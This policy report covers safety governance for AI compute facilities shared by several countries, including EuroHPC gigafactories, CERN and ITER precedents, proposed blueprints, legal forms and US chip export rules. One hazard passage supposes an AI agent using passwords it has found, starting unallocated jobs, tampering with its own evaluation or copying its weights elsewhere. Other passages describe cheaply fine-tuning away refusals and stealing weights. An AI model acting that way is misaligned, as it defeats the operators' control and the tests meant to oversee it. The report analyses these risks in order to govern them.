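# Safety Governance for AI Compute Facilities Shared by Several Countries

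## What a shared AI compute facility is and what can go wrong in one

A shared AI compute facility, or compute pool, is a large AI computing centre that several countries fund together and use under common rules. It may occupy one site or several. Its members divide computing time among their researchers, companies and public bodies, as European states share time on the particle accelerators at CERN. Countries share these facilities mainly because of the cost. According to EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), the rules for the EU's next round of large AI sites, a single site needs an investment of at least €4–5 billion. Few governments would spend that much alone.

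Safety governance covers the rules and bodies that decide who may use the machines, what they may train on them, and what happens to a model that turns out to be dangerous.

### Chips, models and allocations

A compute pool runs on accelerators, which are chips specialised for the arithmetic of AI. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Planners often give the size of a site in "H100-equivalents", based on Nvidia's H100, a GPU on sale since 2022, so that they can compare sites with different hardware. A newer chip that does twice the work of an H100 counts as two.

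Training is the process that makes a model. A program runs very large amounts of text, images or other data through the model and, after each batch, slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights. They are stored in ordinary computer files, and anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a much smaller body of data. Developers use it to add a skill or to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone else with the weights can use it to remove those refusals. Inference is the use of a model to answer questions or carry out tasks, and it does not change the weights.

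A shared facility uses the same accelerators to run AI services and to train models. At the medium-sized sites in its current tender, EuroHPC JU plans to take half of its initial computing time as ready-made AI services, such as hosted models for public administrations and small firms. The other half is for scientists and developers building and training their own models.

A user gets computing time through an allocation, which awards a project a stated amount of time with conditions attached. The usual unit is the GPU-hour, which is one accelerator used for one hour. The conditions matter for safety because a project that breaks them can lose the rest of its time.

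### CERN, ITER and EuroHPC

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, has run particle accelerators near Geneva since the 1950s. About two dozen member states fund it, roughly in proportion to their national income. Its founding convention prohibits work for military purposes and requires it to make its results generally available.

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, and they contribute mostly by building components rather than paying cash. The project is years behind its original schedule and far over its original budget.

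The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), an EU body set up in 2018 and based in Luxembourg, buys supercomputers and gives researchers and companies access to them. According to EuroHPC JU's *High-Performance Computing* (2026), the body's governing board consists of the European Commission, 37 participating states and three private members. EuroHPC already shares AI computing time among countries, so its rules are the closest working precedent for a shared AI compute facility, although CERN and ITER have inspired proposals for a "CERN for AI".

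### What exists now

EuroHPC oversees 19 AI Factories and 13 associated "Antennas". The factories combine AI-optimised supercomputers with data, training and support for users. Their most powerful machine is JUPITER in Germany, with an estimated capacity of about 24,000 H100-equivalents. JUPITER ranked fifth in the November 2026 TOP500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers (EuroHPC JU, *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings*, 2026). A second machine of that class, Alice Recoque in France, arrives in 2027.

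In July 2026 EuroHPC opened a tender for up to seven "AI gigafactories", each meant to reach at least three to four times JUPITER's capacity. The tender has two lots, and each project has an initial phase and an expansion.

| | Lot 1, medium sites | Lot 2, large sites |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | up to 4 | up to 3 |
| Minimum H100-equivalents, initial phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum H100-equivalents, after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
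| EU money per project, initial phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per project, expansion | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |
| Deadline for bids | 4 February 2027 | 3 December 2026 |

Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026) breaks the programme's publicly stated €30 billion into up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments and €20 billion that the Commission hopes to draw from private investors. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the EU's firm commitment at about €1 billion. The remaining €4 billion of EU money depends on a 2028–2034 budget that member states have yet to agree. National governments must at least match the EU's contribution. If they match only the firm part, secure public money comes to about €2 billion, a fifteenth of the €30 billion.

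Private consortia finance, own and run the gigafactories, so this money will not directly pay for construction. Instead, the EU and the participating states promise in advance to buy computing time once the machines work. The EU may spend no more than 17 percent of the cost of a site's computing equipment. Eighteen member states have signed the agreement to buy time jointly.

All bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. *Sliby vs. realita*, Sedlák's report for the Czech site Lupa.cz, says the deadline moved first to 3 December and then to 4 February, and quotes a manager at one prospective bidder who called the latest delay unprofessional. The February date now applies only to Lot 1. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) attributes the delay to member states needing time to complete their budget procedures and submit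 financial commitments. Shared facilities are prone to this kind of delay because the parliaments that fund them work to different calendars.

EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) gave early 2027 as the date for selecting winners and allowed at most 18 more months for operations to start. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) accordingly gave mid-2028 as the date for working sites. Both dates were published before the extensions and now look optimistic for the medium sites, where bids are open until February.

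Some bidders want to spread one gigafactory over several countries. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) describes a plan by Nokia, Nscale, Skeleton, Telia and Verda to link sites at Oulu in Finland, Iru in Estonia, Valmiera in Latvia and a place in Sweden that they have not chosen. EuroHPC allows this if the sites share one governance structure and at least one of them reaches 75,000 H100-equivalents on its own.

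EuroHPC has 37 participating states, including some outside the 27-member EU. In *AI Multilateralism*, Taylor and Tan propose another form of sharing, in which a small coalition of middle powers would jointly own computing capacity, data, models and evaluation tools. Middle powers are countries that have real AI resources but cannot match the United States or China alone. The 36-month plan begins with pilots in green energy trade, nature valuation and biosecurity monitoring. Taylor and Tan cite a cross-border prototype as proof that the idea is feasible, but a prototype is weak evidence that a facility with tens of thousands of accelerators would work.

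### The example pool

This report uses an invented facility, the example pool, to put numbers on design choices. Eight countries own it and pay 30, 20, 15, 10, 10, 5, 5 and 5 percent of its cost. It has 20,000 H100-class accelerators, somewhat fewer than JUPITER has in H100 equivalents and slightly below the minimum for the initial phase of a medium gigafactory.

Two quantities recur whenever a rule refers to the size of a project: the computing time it uses, in GPU-hours, and the arithmetic it performs, in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation on numbers with a fractional part, and the total number of FLOP is the standard measure of a training run. An H100 can perform about 10^15 of them per second at its peak, in the 16-bit number format common in training. Real jobs fall short of the peak because chips wait for data and for one another. A well-run large training job might achieve 40 percent,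 which gives:

- One GPU-hour: 10^15 × 0.40 × 3,600 seconds = 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP.
- One year of the pool: 20,000 accelerators × 8,760 hours = about 175 million GPU-hours.
- Total arithmetic in a year: about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

These are planning figures. Repairs and maintenance reduce the available hours, and a team that trains in an 8-bit format can do up to about twice as much arithmetic per GPU-hour. A rule that depends on a precise FLOP count therefore needs a measurement from the job itself, because the conversion from GPU-hours could be wrong by a factor of two.

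A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per weight per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 4.2 million GPU-hours. That is 2.4 percent of the pool's annual capacity, and half the machines could do it in seventeen days. Fine-tuning the finished model on 100 million tokens takes 6 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 42 GPU-hours, which 32 accelerators could complete in around 80 minutes.

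The second job is a hundred thousand times smaller than the first, but it may be more dangerous if its purpose is to remove the model's refusals. The number of GPU-hours a project uses is therefore a poor measure of how much harm it could do.

### Five hazards

The most familiar hazard is a malicious user who gains access under a false name, through a front company or with a stolen password, and uses the computing time to build a cyberattack tool or help design a biological weapon. In the example pool, a few dozen GPU-hours, requested for an unremarkable student project, would be enough to fine-tune an openly available model, and busy staff are most tempted to approve small requests without close review. EuroHPC JU requires gigafactory operators to screen access requests and extends that duty to capacity that large cloud companies rent and resell. Without this extension, a refused applicant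 could go to a reseller in the same building.

Screening does not prevent a legitimate project from producing a dangerous model. Suppose a university group trains a model to find flaws in widely used software so that the maintainers can repair them. The team members are who they say they are and their purpose is good, but the finished model will find the same flaws for an attacker. General-purpose models can also acquire abilities that their developers did not plan and may not notice. Such an ability is a dangerous capability if it could enable severe harm. Finding it requires an evaluation, which is a structured test of what the model can do or tends to do.

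EuroHPC's tender shows how easily a designer can concentrate on users and leave models to others. Its operating principles on security cover subcontractors, user access, "dual-use" work with both civilian and military applications, and public oversight of each site, but they do not include testing the models that users train. The EU's AI Act partly fills this gap, since the sites must comply with it and it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them. A pool with members outside the EU could not rely on the Act to do this.

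If a project's model weights were stolen, anyone could end up with its model. At two bytes per weight, the 100-billion-weight model above takes up 200 gigabytes, so it fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second could carry it out of the building in under three minutes. The thief might be an outside intruder, a member of staff, another user of the same machines or a foreign intelligence service. Thieves would have a strong financial incentive. At €2 per GPU-hour, a price from one of EuroHPC's worked examples for bidders, training the model costs more than €8 million, while fine-tuning a stolen copy to remove its refusals costs about €80.

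A model can also act outside its limits without any person intending it. Developers increasingly run models as agents, which write and execute code, use other software and work through long tasks with little supervision. An agent pursuing a goal may use a password it has found, start jobs that its project has no allocation for, or interfere with a test meant to evaluate it. This is a particular problem in a compute pool because the pool holds thousands of accelerators on a fast network, next to other projects' data and weights. A model with access to its own weights could also, in principle, copy them elsewhere.

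Misuse by a member state is the hardest hazard to write rules for. A government might use its share of computing time for offensive cyber operations or to surveil its own population, and decline to explain the work on grounds of national security. It might press the facility's staff to let a favoured company proceed despite failing a test. The host state has further options because its police and courts have authority over the buildings and the people in them. Member governments are also well placed to steal model weights or sponsor a malicious user, and the facility would then be investigating one of its own owners.

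### Ownership and copying

In a compute pool, the governments that own the facility also sponsor the researchers and firms it must check. If the example pool stops a project from the country that pays 30 percent of its costs, that country sits on the board that receives the complaint. A government can even be both payer and user. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reports that France will order €100 million of gigafactory capacity for its own public administrations, including research and hospitals. A commercial cloud company, by contrast, checks customers who are outsiders. It loses a sale when it turns one away, and a separate public regulator can punish it for carelessness.

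Public ownership also has advantages for safety. Governments have intelligence about hostile actors that no company has, and they do not need to fill every machine to satisfy investors. The gigafactories give up some of these advantages because their private operators must find customers for most of the capacity. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) argues that the customers with enough demand will probably include the large technology companies Europe wants to depend on less. Such an operator has a commercial reason to be lenient with a big client, just as a publicly owned pool has a diplomatic reason to be lenient with a big member. In both cases, the people who judge a project need some protection from those who stand to lose from a refusal.

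A shared AI compute facility differs from CERN in what its users can take away. Physicists leave CERN with data and publish their findings, but nobody can repeat the experiments without a machine on the scale of its 27-kilometre ring, so whoever controls the machine controls the research. A trained model, however, can run without the facility that produced it. The 200-gigabyte example model fits in the memory of three H100s, which a small company can rent by the hour, so a project that loses its allocation after taking its weights home has lost very little.

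CERN's commitment to open results therefore only partly suits a shared compute facility. Most models trained there will be harmless, and publishing their weights lets other scientists check and build on the work. A facility that withheld every model would also struggle to attract users. But the facility has to act on the few dangerous models before any copies leave its machines.

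## Choosing the purpose, the members and the legal form

The founders of a compute pool have to agree on its purpose before they can write its safety rules. The usual label, "CERN for AI", does not specify a purpose, because people have applied it to projects with little in common. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) traces the phrase to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who suggested it at a Geneva summit in 2017. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use it. Some backers want a public counterweight to the commercial labs, while others want an international institute that tests models, a way to keep Europe competitive in computing, or a joint effort to build the most capable models.

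### Three purposes and the powers they need

In the simplest version, countries buy machines together and divide the computing time among researchers. A European network of AI researchers has promoted publicly owned infrastructure of this kind since 2018, according to CLAIRE's *CERN for AI*. The models trained there belong to the users, so the facility needs powers over other people's work. It must be able to find out who the users are and what they are training, stop a job, and test a model before its weights leave the facility. Contracts can supply most of these powers, because users accept the rules when they accept an allocation of computing time.

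A safety laboratory would instead study models that companies have trained elsewhere. Chatham House, a London think tank, has asked whether the CERN model could let countries work on AI governance without the usual politics. A safety laboratory would need access to unreleased models, either through a contract with the company or by order of a government with authority over it. It would need security at least as strict as the companies' own, because its staff would hold copies of the weights and deliberately draw out dangerous capabilities. It would also need the right to warn governments about a model even if the developer objects.

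The most ambitious purpose is to jointly develop frontier models, which are about as capable as the best in the world. Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, wants to merge existing frontier efforts into one secure and transparent project (*My recent lecture at Berkeley*). Seven European countries launched a smaller project in Paris, a non-profit lab with public computing time and €800 million in private commitments over five years (Libnanews, *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, 2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the lab's initial funding as over €1 billion and its start date as the second quarter of 2027.

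A joint developer checks its own work, so it needs an internal body that can stop a training run or a release against the managers' wishes. If it trains on a shared public machine, it is probably the machine's largest and best-connected user, and the operator has to decide whether the developer goes through the same checks as other users.

### The Centre for Future Generations blueprint

The most detailed design is *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), published by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. It describes an institution that would research reliable AI, train large models, develop applications and work on hardware. The institution would cost €30–35 billion over three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. At least a quarter of its computing and staff spending would go to basic research on making AI trustworthy.

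Political representatives of the member countries would sit on a Member Representative Board, with votes partly weighted by investment. The board would appoint the Executive Director and approve major decisions on scaling up or releasing models, but stay out of daily management. Two boards of independent experts would advise it. The Mission Alignment Board would audit whether the institution was keeping to its purpose and publish part of its findings. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on larger training runs and releases, help write a Safety and Security Framework, and audit how well staff followed it.

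Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive work. Partial members would pay less and take part only in less sensitive projects. Petropoulos and colleagues want the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada among the founders, partly to show that countries outside the EU can meet the entry criteria.

Projects would also fall into two security tiers. Universities and companies across the member countries would do most of the lower-tier work. Projects with dual-use potential, such as AI for cybersecurity, would go to the upper tier, where in-house teams would work at a central facility with very little outside collaboration. A programme's leader would spend three months defending the plan before independent experts, and the institution's managers would then assign the tier. This arrangement is sensible for a compute pool too, since a country can join without gaining access to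 everything. But Petropoulos and colleagues give no procedure for moving a project up a tier if its model turns out to be more dangerous than expected.

The larger gap concerns who can stop a project. Petropoulos and colleagues leave the capability thresholds to the future Safety and Security Framework, which the managers would help to write. The Director of Security would share responsibility for enforcing it, but the Executive Director could dismiss that person. Neither expert board has a stated power to halt a training run. The political board presumably could, but it would receive reports only quarterly, and a large run can start and finish between reports. Under the blueprint, the institution would also rent surplus computing capacity to private companies. The blueprint's only checks on these customers exclude companies that are on sanctions lists or have worrying ties to foreign governments.

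### The multinational developer

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a joint frontier developer for "bridge powers", roughly the middle powers. Its 29 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. They argue that a country without its own frontier models must either depend on American or Chinese systems, which the supplier can restrict or withdraw, or use less AI and fall behind.

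The partnership would concentrate staff in a few core facilities, fewer than it has members, and spread some computing over more sites. Members could contribute money, machines, data or people and receive rights to the resulting models in return. Appointed managers would make decisions quickly under the members' oversight. Most research projects would be small and exploratory, and a few would train very large models.

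Abecassis and colleagues list a commitment to responsible development among the five main design features, but treat it mainly as a goal and a way to attract researchers. They propose no evaluations, capability thresholds or procedure for halting a run. Founding members would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly. The 15-page memo makes a case for the project and could not have settled all of this, but a government that adopted it as written would have no safety rules to go with its budget and talent strategy.

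### Would a joint project make matters worse?

One objection is that a joint developer adds a competitor to a race that already moves too fast. The multinational proposal is open to this objection because it aims to match and perhaps overtake the frontier, and it lists stronger military capabilities among the benefits for members. Abecassis and colleagues reply that a partnership without shareholders could choose safer methods, and that other developers would have to improve their own conduct to compete for scarce researchers. They offer no evidence that competition for staff has had this effect.

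They also expect that members with different interests would find it hard to withhold a model from the rest of the world. They count this as an advantage because it spreads the benefits of AI, but it is a serious drawback if the model is dangerous. Brundage's plan answers the objection better because a merger reduces the number of competitors. However, it requires the leading companies to agree, and a coalition of middle powers cannot compel them.

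Other critics prefer an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and inspects sites. They argue that enforcement and political will are scarcer than research, so another laboratory would take up attention without constraining anyone. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, treats an inspectorate and a shared laboratory as complements. Belfield proposes an international agency to monitor national rules, limits on chip exports to countries that do not comply, and a US-led allied project for frontier training. The Future of Life Institute (2024), an American non-profit, also pairs an inspectorate with a single shared facility, which would release its models under the inspectorate's supervision.

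The inspectorate does not exist, and Belfield expects institutions of this kind to take years or decades to build. A compute pool that opens before the inspectorate does needs its own safety rules. The pool could also help establish the inspectorate. Belfield's plan includes trial audits of data centres, which would be easy to hold at a facility whose owners already accept outside checks.

The objection that middle powers cannot reach the frontier is stronger. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers can preserve some technological independence by acting together. Abecassis and colleagues argue that a coalition could even build frontier models, but their own figures show how hard that would be. In the data they use, the United States had about 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025, and the other G7 countries together had 79,000. They project that a leading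 training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the computing cluster for it will cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. At those prices, the reported initial funding of the European Future AI Lab would pay for about one leading run in 2026, but only a fraction of the cluster.

The case for optimism rests on pooling, talent and efficiency:

- Abecassis and colleagues expected five European gigafactories with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. The current tender requires that size only of the large sites, after expansion.
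- They count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. The figure includes people who left for American companies years ago, so it measures whom a project might try to recruit.
- They cite DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that came close to the frontier while spending less. The Centre for Future Generations points out that DeepSeek still needed infrastructure worth billions of dollars.

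A coalition with tens of billions of euros and several years of steady political support could perhaps get close to the frontier, but the example pool could not. Belfield put the largest training runs of 2024 at around 10^26 FLOP and thought runs of 2 × 10^29 FLOP possible by 2030. The whole pool performs about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP a year, so a 2 × 10^29 FLOP run would occupy it for 800 years. Its eight owners should choose shared time for researchers and add a small safety laboratory of their own. Evaluation is a realistic ambition for countries of this size. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a 2026 call for grant proposals, lists independent evaluation and neutral verification of agreements as two of the roles open to them.

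### Comparing legal forms

The legal form determines how firmly the safety rules bind the governments that wrote them. The four main options differ as follows.

| Form | Time to set up | Power to bind members and users | Who can be sued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty organisation (CERN, ITER) | Years; under three for CERN, 22 for ITER | Binds members under international law; binds users through contracts and site rules | Seldom the organisation itself, because of its immunity |
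| EU joint undertaking (EuroHPC) | 10 months from proposal to launch | EU law binds member states directly; other countries accept the statutes; contracts bind operators and users | The undertaking, mainly in EU courts |
| Jointly owned company | Weeks to register; often far longer to agree terms | Binds shareholders and users by contract | The company, in ordinary courts |
| Federation of national sites | Months for a simple contract | Each site binds its own users; the centre has only the powers in the contracts | Each site operator, usually in its own country |

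CERN took just under three years to set up, from the first intergovernmental meeting in December 1951 to the treaty's entry into force in September 1954. ITER took about 22 years, from a 1985 summit between the United States and the Soviet Union to its agreement's entry into force in 2007. Ratifying the ITER agreement took only about 11 months. Politics and design caused most of the delay before that, including a long dispute over the site. Founders who want to start quickly could copy CERN, which began work in 1952 under a provisional agreement while governments prepared the full treaty.

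A treaty takes longer to agree, but it prevents any single government from rewriting the rules after its own project fails a test. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Hoos and Irgens say CERN's treaty gives it legitimacy and stable funding. They also praise its purely public financing and its council, where each country has both a scientific and a political delegate. They argue that the EU's AI gigafactories have little in common with this model. A treaty can also limit the organisation's immunity where safety requires it. For example, ITER's founding agreement requires it to follow French law on nuclear safety, and a compute pool's treaty could similarly place the pool under an outside AI regulator.

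Petropoulos and colleagues prefer an EU joint undertaking, a body that EU law creates for research partnerships between governments and industry. They commissioned The Good Lobby, a non-profit, to compare six existing institutions, and rejected the CERN form as too slow. Their seven requirements included flexible hiring, private funding, commercial work and a quick start. None concerned the power to stop a project or impose binding rules on a user, so the comparison is a weak guide to choosing a legal form for safety.

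The 10-month figure also makes EuroHPC look quicker to set up than it was. The European Commission managed its budget until 2020, and EU auditors found that it had only 36 staff in 2023, after it struggled to recruit specialists. However, changing an existing joint undertaking can be fairly quick. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the legal basis for the gigafactories, came nine months after the Commission's action plan of April 2025.

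A jointly owned company suits a facility that must buy chips and hire engineers soon. European XFEL, an X-ray laser near Hamburg, is a German limited company with shareholders from about a dozen countries. Anyone it harms can sue it, but limited liability generally protects the shareholders. The owners can usually amend the company's rules by an agreed majority, which is a safety weakness because they could remove a rule that lets staff refuse an owner's project. European XFEL's governments reduced this kind of risk by signing an international convention alongside the company's articles of association.

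In a federation, each country keeps its own machines and signs a contract to share some of their time. EuroHPC can now federate supercomputers it did not help pay for. A member state may ask for a "EuroHPC AI and Compute Infrastructure Seal" for a sufficiently powerful national machine, and EuroHPC then connects it to the shared network. Federation is cheap and politically easy, but a user refused by one site can try the next unless the contracts require every site to honour the refusal.

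EU law requires tighter arrangements for a gigafactory spread over several countries. The sites must work as a single technical system, and the consortium's members must agree in advance how to divide liability. The host organisation in each country answers separately to the EU for the EU money it receives.

### Who may control and join a gigafactory

Founders who use EuroHPC must also accept the EU's ownership rules. Every gigafactory consortium acts through a Coordinator, which signs the hosting agreement with EuroHPC. The Council of the European Union requires the Coordinator to have its headquarters in the EU and to be controlled, directly or indirectly, by people or organisations established there. The definition of control comes from EU competition and money-laundering law and depends on who actually makes the decisions, not only on formal shareholdings.

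This control test applies to the Coordinator and not to every partner. A foreign chip supplier may therefore belong to the consortium if it meets a separate test for participants. Companies from countries outside EuroHPC face restrictions or exclusion where the EU sees a threat to its security, autonomy or strategic interests. There are three ways in:

- The call for bids can admit companies from named countries associated with EU funding programmes, or from other countries that pose no security problem.
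- A country can sign an AI gigafactory Cooperation Agreement with EuroHPC. In principle this lifts the restrictions on its companies, and it also sets the terms on which they may use the machines.
- The call can admit companies from elsewhere if they meet published security requirements, including the protection of classified information.

A country can also join EuroHPC itself if it is associated with Horizon Europe or the Digital Europe Programme, the EU's research and digital funding schemes. It applies to the Governing Board, accepts the statutes in writing and explains how its national supercomputing or quantum strategy fits EuroHPC's aims. But gigafactories must be located in EU member states, and non-EU members cannot vote on which consortia win. Petropoulos and colleagues wanted the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada as equal partners, so their joint undertaking would need rules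 more generous to non-EU members.

Once a gigafactory is running, the Commission and the governments paying for it sit on a public governance body. The operator needs this body's approval before it changes ultimate ownership, moves critical assets out of the EU or significantly alters the site's strategic purpose. Access agreements with foreign organisations also need approval if they raise security concerns. These requirements do not cover an EU company that wants to train a dangerous model. Designers of other facilities could adopt prior approval and extend it to high-risk projects.

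### A form for the example pool

The example pool could combine a company with a short treaty. The company would buy the machines, employ the staff and sign contracts with users, and the eight countries would own it in proportion to their contributions. The treaty would set out the few safety powers that shareholders must not be able to vote away, above all the power to refuse, pause or test any project, including one that a member government sponsors. Eight parliaments might take two or three years to ratify it. The company could order chips and prepare the site in the meantime, but it should not give outside projects any computing time until the treaty binds all eight owners.

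All eight countries would be full members. A country that joined later could start as a partial member, which would pay a smaller contribution and receive computing time for low-risk projects. It would have no vote on safety decisions and no access to restricted models until the full members had seen how it handled its first allocations.

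## Meeting the conditions of chip suppliers and host states

Even if the owners of a compute pool agree on every safety rule, other governments may impose rules of their own. Most accelerators come from American firms, and US export law continues to apply to the chips after delivery. The host country's inspectors and courts also have authority over the machines unless a treaty limits it.

Buying AI chips from non-US suppliers is hard. The Council of the European Union wants EuroHPC to rely on a European supply chain "as far as possible", but EuroHPC's JUPITER supercomputer runs on Nvidia chips and its Alice Recoque will use AMD's. Japan also relies on US chips. Brookings notes that Noetra, a Japanese national project to build models for robotics, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia GPUs. US export rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. The main Chinese alternative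 is Huawei's Ascend AI chips, but the US Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using them could violate US export controls.

### US rules on chips and remote access

For years, a data centre outside China could rent chips to a Chinese company that could not legally buy them. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this to a 2009 opinion that providing cloud computing was not an export. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security reaffirmed that view in 2014 and narrowed it with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November.

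Under the new rule, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The rule's summary shows that the control depends on the customer's headquarters and applies to data centres overseas generally. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes it as a control on data centres located in embargoed countries, which would make it irrelevant to most pools.

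"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). A chip's TPP is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. For the example pool:

- One H100: 989 trillion operations × 16 bits ≈ 15,800 TPP.
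- The threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s, or 3.8 percent of the pool.
- A year's use of 760 H100s: about 6.7 million GPU-hours.

The 100-billion-weight model described earlier needs about 4.2 million GPU-hours, so a Chinese company could train it at the pool without reaching the threshold. The export rule therefore cannot replace the pool's own limits on users. A cautious operator would add up the use of all such customers, since the threshold is an aggregate.

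Morrison Foerster describes several features of the rule that matter to a shared facility. Sites that are networked to balance workloads and share resources count as one data centre, so a federation cannot stay below the threshold by spreading a customer over five countries. The rule still applies when American chips are put into a server built elsewhere. It also covers a later change of use, even if the holder of the chips took no part in the original sale. A pool that bought its machines for European universities might therefore need a licence before renting a large block to a Chinese-owned firm. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use.

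Older rules apply to the chips themselves. According to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply chips to companies headquartered in embargoed countries, wherever the chips are going, and should investigate who ultimately owns a buyer.

Licence requirements also depend on where the machines are. The November rule adds a requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports, which *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) describes as monthly. A pool with machines in Singapore would therefore need a licence for chips that an American cloud company could install there without one. Most European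 countries, Japan, South Korea and Canada face no such general requirement, which is a practical reason to choose one of them as host.

The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export system for governments that tolerate evasion. So one member's lax enforcement could cut off chips for a facility that seven other countries help pay for.

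Two bills introduced in Congress in 2025 go further. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to have a mechanism for verifying their location before they are exported, and require exporters to report signs of diversion. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit authority over access to controlled chips through the cloud. Both bills will lapse if they have not become law when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and would then have to be reintroduced. A pool can prepare for location checks at little cost by keeping an inventory of every accelerator by serial number and letting outside auditors inspect it.

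### What licences have required in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates is an example of the conditions a large foreign site may have to accept. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, agreed to remove Huawei equipment and sell its Chinese investments before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. US law keeps individual licences confidential, so outsiders cannot check exactly what G42 must report or whom it must refuse to serve.

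*A Gulf-European Pathway to Middle Power AI*, from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, reports that the restrictions attached to American hardware limit whom Gulf data centres can serve. European companies are attractive customers because they can rent chips without raising the security concerns that Chinese access does. The US government therefore has a large say in whom an operator serves, even though the operator owns the building and pays for the machines.

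The best public example of how such conditions are worded is a US rule on licences for exporting certain chips to China, published in January (Federal Register, 2026). The buyer must use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access, and total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to American customers. The cap protects American supply and is not relevant to a pool in Europe, but the customer checks are close to what a pool needs for its own safety.

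Governments can also impose conditions after a facility has opened. Brookings recounts that in June 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order. A pool that records each user's nationality and each company's ownership could comply with a similar order by removing a few accounts. Without those records, it might have to stop work for all eight members.

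### Pax Silica and China's export controls

Pax Silica is a US-led declaration on securing the supply chains of AI, from critical minerals to chips and models. It has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and, since June 2026, the European Union. Signatories get closer cooperation with their main chip supplier, but it is unclear what they must do in return. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter stating that signatories could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organisation, which Kazakhstan had joined while also signing Pax Silica.

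Brookings points out that the phrase is broad enough to cover a middle-power project with no link to Beijing. That is a fair reading, but the draft is weak evidence of policy because it was undated and Reuters could not establish whether anyone would send it. A pool that runs on American chips and screens out embargoed customers seems an unlikely target. Its founders should still ask the State Department for a written answer before they order hardware, since they will have less bargaining power once they have paid.

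China also has export controls on AI. In August 2020 the government added several AI techniques, including speech synthesis and personalised recommendation, to its catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a licence. Tighter controls could also cover running a Chinese model on machines abroad. Under such controls, researchers at a pool could probably still fine-tune the Chinese open-weight models they had already downloaded, but they might not be able to install the next generation. A pool that wants to test unreleased Chinese models for dangerous capabilities might need the Chinese government's approval for the model and would have to follow US rules on the chips.

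### Host-state law at ITER and CERN

ITER and CERN both have treaties that protect them from interference by their hosts, but they deal with safety law differently.

Under its 2006 agreement, ITER must follow French law on nuclear safety, radiation protection, licensing, occupational health and the environment. It had to apply for a licence as a French operator would, and the government granted one in November 2012 after more than two years of review. French inspectors visit the site, and the regulator can withhold approval for the next stage of work, as it did in 2022, halting part of the reactor's assembly. ITER's immunities still protect it in other matters.

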